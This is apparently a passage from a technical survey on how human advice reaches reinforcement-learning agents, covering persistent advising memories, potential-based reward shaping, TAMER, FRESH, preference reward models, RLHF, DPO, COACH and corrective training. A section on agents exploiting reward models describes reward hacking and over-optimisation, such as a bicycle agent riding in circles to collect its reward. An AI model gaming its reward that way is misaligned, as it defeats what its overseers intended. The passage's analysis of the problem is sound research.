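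The method must then list the states that lead to the one the advisor rated. On the lake, a map shows them. For camera images, the designer would need a model that predicts the next image from the current one and the action, and would have to run it backwards to find every image that could come before the hole. Even a perfect explanation of the policy would only give the reasons for the car's choices, which might not include where each move leads. A tabular agent without a map would have the same problem. Advice about actions, such as "don't turn right here", avoids this problem.

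The base rate is one divided by the number of actions, which works for four moves but not for a steering wheel that can turn to any angle, because with infinitely many actions the base rate would be 0. A more serious problem is that each exact angle also has probability 0 under the policy, and fusion can't change that because it multiplies the odds. Limited explainability doesn't cause this problem, which comes from the choice of actions and would affect a table too. The designer can avoid it by giving advice about ranges of angles. If the policy turns more than 10 degrees to the right with probability 0.2, a warning that multiplies the odds by 0.5 lowers that probability to 0.11. But networks for continuous control often output only the mean and spread of a bell curve, and a bell curve with one side lowered is no longer a bell curve, so the network cannot output the fused policy exactly.

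Finally, the method has to store the result, which in the table means overwriting an entry. With a network, the designer has to train on the image until the output reaches the fused probability, and this also changes the outputs for other images in proportion to the inner products. An explanation might help predict those changes, but the designer can also calculate the inner products directly, and neither prevents the changes. The designer could instead leave the weights alone and apply the factor whenever the car makes a decision. Other outputs then stay the same, but the system needs a separate memory for the advice and a way to recognise when it applies.

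### How later training erases advice

If the designer trains the advice into the network anyway, every later update can change the output again. Ordinary experience in B disturbs the advice about A, just as the advice about A disturbs B. Researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting* when an agent loses much of what it had learned in this way.

Most experiments test for forgetting after a switch from one task to another. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) trained agents on versions of CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must balance a pole. The versions are named after planets, and the agents trained on Mars, then Jupiter, then Earth. The table gives their average return on Jupiter over 50 repetitions.

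| Algorithm | At the end of training on Jupiter | After training on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO** (policy-based, usually with a critic) | 498 | 21.6 |
| **SAC-Discrete** (actor-critic) | 493 | 52.1 |
| **DQN** (value-based) | 404 | 75.2 |

All three agents trained on Mars first, yet they still did about as well there as when that training ended. So the time since an agent learned something is a poor guide to whether the agent will retain it. How the later task resembles the earlier one may matter more, but *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has yet quantified this relationship in reinforcement learning, so a designer cannot look up how long a piece of advice is likely to last.

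The Jupiter results also include an agent that keeps specialist policies in a memory and recognises which environment it is in. Its result fell from 468 to 461.3. Like the separate features in the two-room experiment, the memory protects old behaviour by keeping it apart from new learning.

Old data can also protect it. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in sequence, starting with perpendicular parking. When the task changed to diagonal parking, PPO and another algorithm, Drama, quickly stopped succeeding at perpendicular parking. SAC kept succeeding at it as long as its *replay buffer*, a store of past experience it keeps training on, held enough examples of that task. SAC forgot too as new experience filled the buffer.

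These experiments measured the loss of skills that agents had learned for themselves and did not test advice, but advice trained into a network depends on the same weights. A warning is also vulnerable because a value-based agent that follows it stops taking the action and so collects no new evidence about it. Updates from other experience can then slowly raise the network's estimate of that action's value, and nothing corrects the error until the agent tries the action again. Trying it does little harm in a simulation, but a real car would have to drive into the hole to correct the estimate.

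A network can forget advice even when the task stays the same. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats forgetting as a property of learning updates in general. A designer can check for it by occasionally feeding the advised states back into the network and reading the probabilities it outputs. This check doesn't require an explanation of the network, and an explanation would not prevent the forgetting.

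### Keeping the advice outside the network

*Persistent advising* stores advice in a separate memory and consults it when the agent chooses an action. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues developed the method in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) because most interactive systems discard a recommendation after one use, so the advisor has to repeat it whenever the agent returns to the same state.

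Bignold and colleagues' agent follows a new recommendation immediately and records it in a look-up table alongside the current state. If the agent returns to that state and the advisor says nothing, it reuses the stored action with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% each episode. Otherwise it acts on its own value estimates, with occasional random moves. They tested this in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They divided position and velocity into 20 ranges each, giving 400 states, and used ordinary tabular Q-learning.

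The advisor was a program that gave correct recommendations about 95% of the time and was available on 47% of steps. Both figures came from an earlier trial with people. The program intervened an average of 134,590 times per experiment when the agent discarded its advice, and 255 times when the agent kept it. Part of this drop results from the experiment's design, because the program never advised the second agent twice about the same state. The agent that kept the advice also learned faster.

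The falling probability matters because some of the stored advice is wrong. When Bignold and colleagues made the agent follow stored advice every time, it did well for a few episodes but then collected so many wrong recommendations that the car could no longer build up speed. Making the agent less likely to follow the advice over time solved this for the 95% advisor. With an advisor who was right only 47% of the time, the agent did better when it discarded each recommendation after one use.

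A look-up table only helps if the agent returns to exactly the same state, which hardly ever happens when states are camera images or precise joint angles. One remedy is to store general rules, which Bignold and colleagues found helped about as much as advice for single states and required far fewer interactions. But when states are camera images, checking whether a rule applies requires a detector.

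*Broad-persistent advising* instead lets a program decide which states are similar. *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2023) uses K-means clustering, which divides the states into K groups by repeatedly assigning each state to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its states, until the groups settle. The memory then stores an action for a cluster, and the agent can reuse it anywhere in that cluster. In tests with simulated advisors on Cart-Pole and a simulated household robot, this raised the reward by up to 37% over using each piece of advice once, with the same number of interactions.

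To choose K, the number of clusters, Nguyen and colleagues added clusters until another one no longer made the groups much tighter. Liang and Cruz (2026) point out in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* that this gave only four clusters for the robot, whose input was a 64-by-64 colour image. Such a memory can distinguish just four situations, and it groups images by how similar their 12,288 colour values are. Two images that differ only by a small obstacle could fall into the same cluster even if they call for opposite actions.

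Liang and Cruz replace the clusters with a learned *encoder*, a network that turns the last 16 states into a short list of numbers, called a code. They train it on the behaviour of a teacher network that has already learned the task, so that the code helps predict the teacher's next action. The encoder then stays fixed. Codes tend to be close together when the teacher would act similarly, which is a better basis for reusing advice than similar pixels. The agent looks for stored codes that point in nearly the same direction as the current one and takes the five closest. If the actions are discrete, the agent chooses by a vote among the five advised actions. If the actions are continuous, it averages the five, provided they do not differ too much.

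Liang and Cruz counted how often each kind of memory supplied an action. Inverted Pendulum is a version of Cart-Pole with continuous forces, and Ant is a four-legged robot with eight motors that must learn to walk. In the last column, the robot cannot sense its body's velocity. LSTM and Mamba are two encoder designs.

| Matching method | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant, velocity hidden |
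|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact state** | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **K-means** | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| **Encoder (LSTM)** | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| **Encoder (Mamba)** | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

The top row shows that a look-up table of advice is practically useless in these tasks. The other counts are weaker evidence of quality, because a memory that matched every state would score highest. K-means used only two clusters for Ant, so almost any state would match some stored advice. Liang and Cruz also let advice fade more slowly in their own method, which may account for part of its lead in the first two tasks.

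The encoder sped up early learning in Cart-Pole and both Ant tasks more than the other advising methods. Some of this gain may come from the teacher's behaviour, as Liang and Cruz acknowledge, since the encoder has learned from an agent that can already do the task. The same memory could do harm later in training. In Inverted Pendulum, the agent's reward fell, probably because it was averaging advice from situations that did not match. In Ant, a looser similarity threshold led to more reuse of advice and a better start, but eventually kept the agent from settling on a good policy. Checking that the five memories agree does not fully solve this, because they can agree even when all five are mismatched.

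The advisor was again simulated, gave advice on half of all steps and was always right in the main experiments. No person could keep that up for thousands of episodes. In another test, where 90% of the advice was correct, the encoder was as sensitive to mistakes as the other methods, because it only detects whether two situations are similar and does not measure the quality of the advice.

An external memory protects advice from interference, and a person can list what it contains or delete a mistake. But it is harder to predict where the agent will apply each item, because that now depends on the encoder, which is a neural network. The protection is also temporary. Bignold and colleagues let stored advice fade on the assumption that the agent's own policy will have absorbed it by then. Their agent used a table, so training in other states could not overwrite what it had absorbed. A neural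 network may forget the advice once the stored copy has faded. Keeping the advice active for longer would delay this, but in Liang and Cruz's experiments old advice held the agent back, and they suggest making it fade faster.

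## Advice through rewards and values

A designer can put advice into the network itself, rather than an external memory, by changing the rewards and letting ordinary training determine which weights to adjust. This works with any network, but the agent will maximise the total of the new rewards, which may not be what the advisor meant.

Suppose the advisor knows that [2,2] lies on the way to the goal, and the designer gives the car a bonus of 0.5 whenever it enters that cell. With γ = 0.9, driving from [2,2] to the goal takes two moves and is worth 0.9. But the car can also move left to [2,1] and back, collecting 0.5 on every second move. Doing this forever is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.81) = 2.37, so with the bonus, the best policy never reaches the goal.

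Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts the best-known real case in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the reward repeatedly. Giving each bonus only once stops it from accumulating, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers.

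### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a promising state earns a bonus, and leaving it costs about as much. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

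[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The terms in between cancel because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, shaping lowers the return of every policy from that state by Φ(s₀), so the best policy doesn't change.

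On the lake, the designer could set Φ([2,2]) to 0.5 and all other potentials to 0. The car then receives 0.45 for entering the cell and −0.5 for leaving it. The table shows the return from [2,2] for the two policies.

| Policy | No advice | Simple bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drive to the goal** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Go back and forth forever** | 0 | 2.37 | −0.5 |

Potential-based shaping lowers both returns by exactly 0.5.

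In tasks with finite episodes, the final state needs a potential of 0, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Otherwise the last term stays in the sum, and the agent earns extra reward for ending in some states rather than others. An advisor's rating of −2 for a hole therefore can't be used as its potential, because the episode ends there. The designer would have to raise the potentials of cells along a safe route instead.

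When Q-values are stored in a table, potential-based shaping is another way to write advice into the entries. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a Q-learning agent with shaping behaves the same as an unshaped agent whose entries Q(s,a) start at the potential Φ(s), provided that both agents choose actions by comparing their estimates within a state. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming this equivalence for a neural network.

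### Turning any advice into a potential

Most advisors would find it easier to say "move right or down" than to choose a potential for every state. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *dynamic potential-based advice* (DPBA), which was meant to turn any advice into a potential. The designer writes the advice as a reward A(s,a), such as +1 for moving right or down and 0 otherwise. While the agent trains, a second learner estimates a potential Φ(s,a), using −A as its reward. Once this estimate has settled, Φ(s,a) is roughly −A(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′), so the shaping reward γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) is roughly A(s,a). The agent therefore seems to receive the advice as a reward without changing which policy is optimal.

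Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. Because the potential now depends on the action, shaping lowers the values of different actions in the same state by different amounts:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

The action with the highest shaped value Q′ may not be the best one, so the agent has to add the current potential Φ back to Q′ before it chooses. Harutyunyan and colleagues thought that the agent need only add back the initial potential, which is 0 if Φ starts at 0. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is true only for the first step, after which the current potential is no longer 0.

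They tested this on a two-by-two grid, with an advisor who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent using DPBA never settled on the best policy, even when they made it explore more, but the agent using the corrected formula did. When the advisor rewarded moves towards the goal, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without any advice, because good advice makes Φ more and more negative during training. By the time the agent adds Φ back, it is more negative than the values that shaped the earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the recommended moves.

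Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), doesn't change the rewards at all. The agent learns Q from the environment and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

The minus sign is needed because Φ stores the negated advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent learns without the advice, so bad advice can delay learning but can't change the policy the agent eventually reaches.

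PIES found the best policy on the small grid despite the bad advisor. With good advice, it also learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart-Pole, where the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the quality of the advice, so on the small grid the bad advice faded over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50. A designer who knew the advice was bad wouldn't use it, so these results provide little evidence of how well PIES works when the quality of the advice is unknown. The experiments used only tables and linear models.

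### What the guarantee means for a network

The proof covers every policy, not only optimal ones, which matters because a deep network rarely reaches the optimal policy. From a given starting state, a policy falls short of the best possible return by the same amount under the shaped and original rewards. For example, if training ends with a policy whose shaped return is 0.1 below the best possible, its original return is also 0.1 below the best.

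The guarantee does not cover which policy the network learns or how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which derives potentials from a language model's judgements, acknowledges that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by drawing exploration away from useful states. Its pilot experiment did not use the shaping, so it is still unknown whether those judgements help in practice. Bahrpeyma also cites work by Gupta and colleagues, who found settings where potential-based shaping made performance much worse.

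Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state does not change the ranking of policies in theory, but it can affect how well a network learns. If the constant is 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward falls by 0.1 for an ordinary move and by 1 for the last move of an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a shift of this kind can make shaping more effective, including in deep reinforcement learning on Cart Pole and Mountain Car. If the agent's initial estimates are close to 0, a small positive reward makes a move look better than the untried alternatives, and a small negative one makes it look worse. With a table, the designer could change the initial estimates instead, but that is difficult with a network.

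Replay buffers cause another problem when the potential changes during training. The terms in the proof still cancel if the potential used when the agent arrives in a state is also used when it leaves. But if a program updates only one of the two terms in a stored reward, they no longer cancel. The program can recompute both terms with the latest potential, as Bahrpeyma explains, but then the network has to learn a slightly different task after every update.

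*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), developed mainly for bonuses that encourage exploration, corrects the bonus using the agent's own value estimates, so that an action the agent considers inferior cannot become the best one. This allows more kinds of bonus than restricting the bonus to a potential. According to Bahrpeyma, it worked on the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where potential-based corrections did not help. But the protection depends on estimates that may be wrong, particularly early in training, when an agent most needs advice.

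### Learning to predict a trainer's feedback

The methods so far require someone to write the advice as a formula. TAMER, which Brad Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, lets a trainer watch the agent and signal approval or disapproval instead. The system fits a function Ĥ(s,a) to these signals, and the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. The agent doesn't add up future rewards, because TAMER relies on the trainer to consider each action's consequences when judging it. TAMER also doesn't use the environment's reward, so there is no original task for a guarantee to preserve.

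*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model in TAMER with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The input was the last two screen images, 51,200 pixels in total. An encoder, trained beforehand on images from random play, compressed this input to 100 numbers. The trainers' feedback then only had to train a small network on those numbers, which is partly why the system needed so little feedback. The system also kept all the feedback and trained on it repeatedly.

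Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. On average, the agents beat their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. The original TAMER failed on the same images, and two standard deep reinforcement learning methods fail at this game even after 50 to 100 million steps. Bowling is hard for those methods because the points arrive long after the throw, but a person can see immediately whether a throw was good.

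Even here the meaning of the feedback was uncertain. Trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the action that mattered. Warnell and colleagues therefore applied each signal to everything the agent had done in roughly the last four seconds. The delay assumed in earlier work on TAMER gave worse results. People also tend to praise improvement, so an action that earns approval from a beginner may not earn it later. A fixed Ĥ can't represent this change. Advise avoids predicting a reward by treating labels as information about the policy, and Deep COACH treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour.

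*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) adds predicted human feedback to the environment's reward. A person watches recordings of the agent's play and marks states and actions as good or bad. A network learns to predict these marks, and the agent receives an extra 0.2 for choosing the action the network rates highest and 0.1 for reaching a state it rates as good.

A network makes a prediction for any image, even one unlike those the person has judged. FRESH therefore uses an *ensemble* of ten predictors for actions and ten for states, each learning from a different random sample of the feedback. The predictors share their early layers. If they disagree too much, the agent gets no bonus. In Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert, while Deep TAMER had scored about 180. In Skiing, FRESH matched the expert. With only one predictor of each type, its average in Bowling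 fell below the expert's and the results varied more.

The published formula measures the ensemble's disagreement about actions as the standard deviation of the action numbers that the predictors choose. This is a weakness because whether the agent receives a bonus can depend on the order in which the actions are numbered. If "up" is action 2 and "down" is action 3, an even split between them gives a standard deviation of about 0.53, which is below the threshold of 1 and so passes. An even split between actions 1 and 4 gives 1.58, which fails.

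The bonuses in FRESH are not potential-based, and early in training the agent could get stuck repeating the same states to collect them. Xiao and colleagues solved this by adding a penalty whenever the screen barely changed. They suggest that turning the predictions into a potential would be a better solution.

### Reward models trained on preferences

A person who compares two clips doesn't have to decide how good either of them is. To learn from these comparisons, the system needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that a network predicts for clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

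P(A preferred to B) = e^{R(A)} / (e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}).

With totals of 2 and 1, the model gives a 73% probability that the person will choose A. Training makes the person's actual choices more probable by adjusting the network to minimise −log P for the clip they chose. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so a less probable choice changes the network more. The trained network is called a *reward model*, and the agent learns from its predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

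Paul Christiano and colleagues combined this method with deep reinforcement learning in 2017. To save effort, they trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Warnell and colleagues say the method requires around 10 million steps of simulation, compared with a few thousand steps for Deep TAMER.

Only the difference between the totals affects the probability, so many reward functions can fit the same answers. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which the car drives around the hole at [1,1] to one in which it falls in. A network could fit this preference by penalising the hole or by rewarding a harmless cell that appears only in the first clip. More comparisons can rule out the second explanation only if they include clips for which the two explanations predict different choices. People can explain their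 preferences, but the basic method records only which clip they chose.

Developers of language models have adopted the same approach, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the standard version, the model first learns from examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

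Later variants changed where the judgements come from and how training uses them. In Constitutional AI, from 2022, a language model critiques and compares responses according to a written list of principles. Anyone can read the principles, but a neural network still applies them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), from 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with an implicit reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. This reward compares the probability of response y to prompt x under the model being trained, π, with its probability under a reference model, π_ref, and the constant β scales the result. Anyone with access to both models can calculate the reward, but it does not explain why one response scores higher than another.

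By 2026, researchers were also using pretrained models to judge agents in visual tasks. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses preferences from a model that processes both images and text to learn a potential instead of a complete reward. In principle, mistakes in the preferences can slow learning but can't make the wrong policy optimal. Bahrpeyma treats this guarantee as a claim that hasn't been independently verified.

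### How agents exploit reward models

A reward model puts a second network between the advisor and the policy. A person can read the score it gives to any clip, but not what the score is based on. Even rare mistakes matter, because training the policy amounts to a search for high scores, which finds bad behaviour that the model overrates as readily as good behaviour that it scores correctly. Bahrpeyma considers this *over-optimisation* the main risk of the approach. A reward model may be accurate on the clips that people compared and fail on the new behaviour that the agent develops in response to it.

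Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2023. It would have taken too many people to judge responses throughout training, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" judge and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept going up, while the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. When they optimised by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold score closely followed the curve

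d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the responses had moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the one in DPO). The peak is at d = α/2β, and optimising beyond it makes the responses worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. Because the gold judge was also a network, the experiment measured how far one network drifts from another, and the drift from real human judgement could be larger or smaller.

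Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that combining several reward models in an ensemble reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the models sometimes shared the same errors. Likewise, the predictors in FRESH can agree because they have all learned the same error.

Poor explainability is part of the problem. If someone could see that a reward model rewarded length or flattery, they could correct it before training the policy. But Randløv and Alstrøm could read every term of their bicycle reward, having written it themselves, and still didn't foresee that riding in circles would be rewarded. They would also have needed to know what the agent could do in its environment.

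People can also detect over-optimisation without understanding the reward model, by judging samples of the agent's latest behaviour and checking whether their judgements still match the model's scores. Retraining the reward model on these judgements corrects the errors they reveal, but also changes what the agent is trained to maximise. The check is even simpler in Bowling, because the game provides a score. When the environment supplies such a reward, a designer can also limit the harm from the learned model's errors by using the model only as a potential function for reward shaping. Most of what people want from a language model has no such reward.

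## Advice through actions, updates and training data

When advice takes the form of a reward, the agent still has to discover which behaviour earns it. A person can influence a network more directly, without understanding how it works, by replacing its chosen action, using feedback to set the direction of its weight updates, or adding better examples to its training data.

### Replacing the chosen action

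Suppose the car is in [2,2] and about to move right, into the hole, and a person overrides it with "down". The override saves the car, but what the network learns from it depends on the learning algorithm. A value-based agent can use the experience like any other, because the Q-learning correction needs only the state, action, reward and next state, whoever chose the action. Basic policy-gradient methods are *on-policy*, which means their learning rule relies on the agent's own policy having chosen every action.

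An override breaks this assumption. In REINFORCE with softmax preferences, taking action a and then receiving a return G changes the preference for a by

αG(1 − π(a|s)).

If π(a|s) is 0.01, the change to the preference for action a is nearly as large as it can be, but the agent would normally make it on only one visit in a hundred. A person who forces the action on every visit makes the total change a hundred times too large. Negative returns are a bigger problem because each one lowers the preference. Normally the agent would soon stop choosing the action, but if the person keeps forcing it, the preference falls without limit, and in a network these updates also change the outputs for other states. The designer can leave the overridden steps out of training, but then the network learns nothing from them and the person has to step in again next time.

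Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018), in *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, report that even PPO, a more robust policy-based algorithm, diverged with the slightest amount of overriding. Their remedy, Directed Policy Gradient (DPG), makes the advice part of the policy. The network receives the advice as a second input, in the form of probabilities π_H(a|s), and multiplies them by its own probabilities π_L(a|s) as the last step of its calculation:

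π(a|s) = π_L(a|s) π_H(a|s) / Σ_b π_L(b|s) π_H(b|s)

Advise uses the same product, but with a table instead of a neural network. In DPG, the agent draws its actions from the combined policy π, and training adjusts that same π, so learning stays on-policy. When nobody gives advice, π_H assigns every action the same probability and cancels out. When a human orders an action, π_H gives that action a probability of 1 and all others 0.

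Plisnier and colleagues do not discuss how the formula limits what the network learns from advice. An order makes π(a|s) equal to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient for that step is 0. The network learns nothing about the right move in that state and can learn only from the other moves in the episode, which earn higher returns if the order helped the agent reach the goal. A suggestion leaves some gradient, but the stronger it is, the less the network learns from following it. If the network gives all four moves equal probability and the advisor gives "down" 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the factor 1 − π for "down" falls from 0.75 to 0.3.

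Plisnier and colleagues tested DPG on a 29-by-27 grid divided into five rooms with narrow doors. The agent chose whether to head for the goal or for a particular door. A program gave it an order before about 5% of its choices, or roughly 1,000 orders in 1,000 episodes. The advised agent did much better than an unadvised one from early on. Rewards given equally often, −5 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one, made no detectable difference at the start and helped slightly by the end.

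In a second comparison, 700 orders led to a slightly better policy than 10,000 punishments. This result is hard to interpret because the program gave an order before every choice until the 700 ran out. Unless the researchers' program departs from the published formula, the gradient was 0 during that period, so the network must have learned afterwards.

Plisnier and colleagues use a two-state task to show that a policy-gradient agent can cope with wrong advice. In the first state, the agent can either collect 1 point or move to the second, where one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10. A mistaken advisor always forces the losing action. A Q-learning agent values the second state at 10 because its update uses the value of the best available action, so it keeps moving there and losing 10 points. A policy-gradient agent learns from the returns it receives, so it learns to take the 1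 point instead.

The policy-gradient agent can also overrule a wrong suggestion, but only if its network gives the right action a very high probability. If the advice favours the wrong one of two actions by 99 to 1, the network must favour the right one by 9,801 to 1 for the agent to choose wrongly only 1% of the time. These are worked examples, and Plisnier and colleagues report no training runs with wrong advice.

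### Letting feedback set the update

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, puts the person's feedback f where REINFORCE has the return:

Δθ = αf ∇log π(a|s)

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. The agent needs no reward model and no learned critic, because the person is the critic. The theory of policy gradients permits this if the feedback equals, on average, the action's *advantage*,

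A(s,a) = q(s,a) − v(s),

where both values refer to the agent's current policy. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in that state.

The same action can therefore deserve praise at first and criticism later. For example, going right from a cell might be worth 0, going left 0.4 and going down 0.8. While the car nearly always goes right, v(s) is close to 0 and going left has an advantage of about 0.4. Once the car has learned to go down, v(s) is close to 0.8 and going left has an advantage of about −0.4. The advantage of going down has by then dropped to about 0, so the trainer can stop praising it.

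MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback like this. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain cells. The dog followed a script. Its behaviour in the first two episodes was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third it was always alright. The participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For the same first step of the third episode, the average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

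So people take the learner's recent behaviour into account, but their ratings do not match the advantage exactly. A dog that has always performed alright and does so again has an advantage of 0, yet it received a rating of −18.3. Those participants seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

The researchers then used COACH to train a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each one, so COACH applied feedback to an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones count for less. For ordinary feedback, each gradient lost 5% of its weight per step, so a decision made one second earlier kept about a fifth of its original weight. A separate button for strong praise used a trace that hardly faded, so it could reward a whole sequence of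 actions.

One of the co-authors used COACH to train five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several steps. It could also unlearn a behaviour after praise. After many rewards for standing still in front of a ball, one more, weaker reward made the robot drive off, because TAMER treated that reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of standing still. In COACH, any praise strengthens the action. The policy was a linear function of hand-designed image features, so this experiment did not involve a deep network.

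Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH leaves out the discount factor, γ, when it weights its updates, so it can settle on a policy that suits distant rewards when the task favours near ones. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. They prove that it converges whether the trainer's signals are rewards, advantages or right-or-wrong labels. The designer therefore need not know in advance which of the three a trainer will use, which helps with the condition that advice should have a defined meaning. However, the proof assumes that the trainer is consistent. For right-or-wrong labels, it also assumes that training comes close to the best policy, which a deep network may not do.

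Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to a policy network that sees only the screen of the video game Minecraft. Deep COACH needed several additions:

- **A pretrained encoder.** As in Deep TAMER, an encoder learned beforehand from images of random play, 10,000 in this case, and feedback trained only two small layers on top. Keeping the encoder fixed also limits forgetting.
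- **Replay of feedback.** The system stores each signal with up to ten steps that led to it, and trains on random samples from this store.
- **An entropy bonus.** Training rewards the network for keeping its probabilities close to equal, so that a few signals are enough to change which action comes first.
- **Predictable behaviour.** The agent always takes its most probable action. The theory calls for random sampling, but trainers find a randomly varying agent hard to judge.

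Two of the authors acted as trainers. They used fewer than 100 feedback signals, in 10 to 15 minutes, to teach the agent to walk to a gold block and, in a separate task, to patrol the edge of a room. Late in the patrol task, the agent sometimes cut across the middle. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Further training on the stored feedback usually corrected it within a few updates, but in some runs with Deep TAMER the forgetting was permanent.

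Replaying feedback fits poorly with the idea behind COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison between an action and the agent's policy at that moment. By the time the system reuses the feedback, the policy has changed. Deep COACH corrects for the change in the action's probability but does not correct the feedback itself. Praise for a mediocre move that was once an improvement can therefore keep supporting that move after the agent has learned a better one, although this may not matter much in 15-minute sessions.

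### Adding to the training data

A value-based agent can learn from actions it did not choose, so a person can teach it by putting better experience into its replay buffer. This experience can come from demonstrations before training, or from corrections and takeovers during training.

HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines both sources. *ReF-HIL* (2026) follows the same general procedure with a robot arm and five tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. A person first performs each task successfully 20 times. The arm then practises by itself while the person watches and corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick. The final tests of the system's components exclude human intervention, which can make a poor policy look good.

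A value network trained only on good examples may greatly overestimate the value of actions that nobody has tried. The robot arm has to try some of these actions to test these estimates, and corrections then show it how to recover. *ReF-HIL* also shapes the value network's estimates around the actions the person chose.

Taking over a robot requires someone who can control it well. *Relative feedback* requires less skill, because the person only says in which direction to change an action, as in "more to the left". An earlier algorithm for such feedback is, confusingly, also called COACH. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes it as adjusting a linear policy with each correction, while a second linear model predicts the person's feedback and determines the size of the adjustment. In *CueLearner* (2025), Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues sought a method that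 works with deep networks and does not need the person for every correction.

They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal 5 to 15 metres away without hitting anything. CueLearner works in two stages:

1. The robot proposes random directions. For each one, the advisor says that it is already right, or that it should turn clockwise or anticlockwise. A network φ learns to predict these answers as a small correction, 20° in this task.
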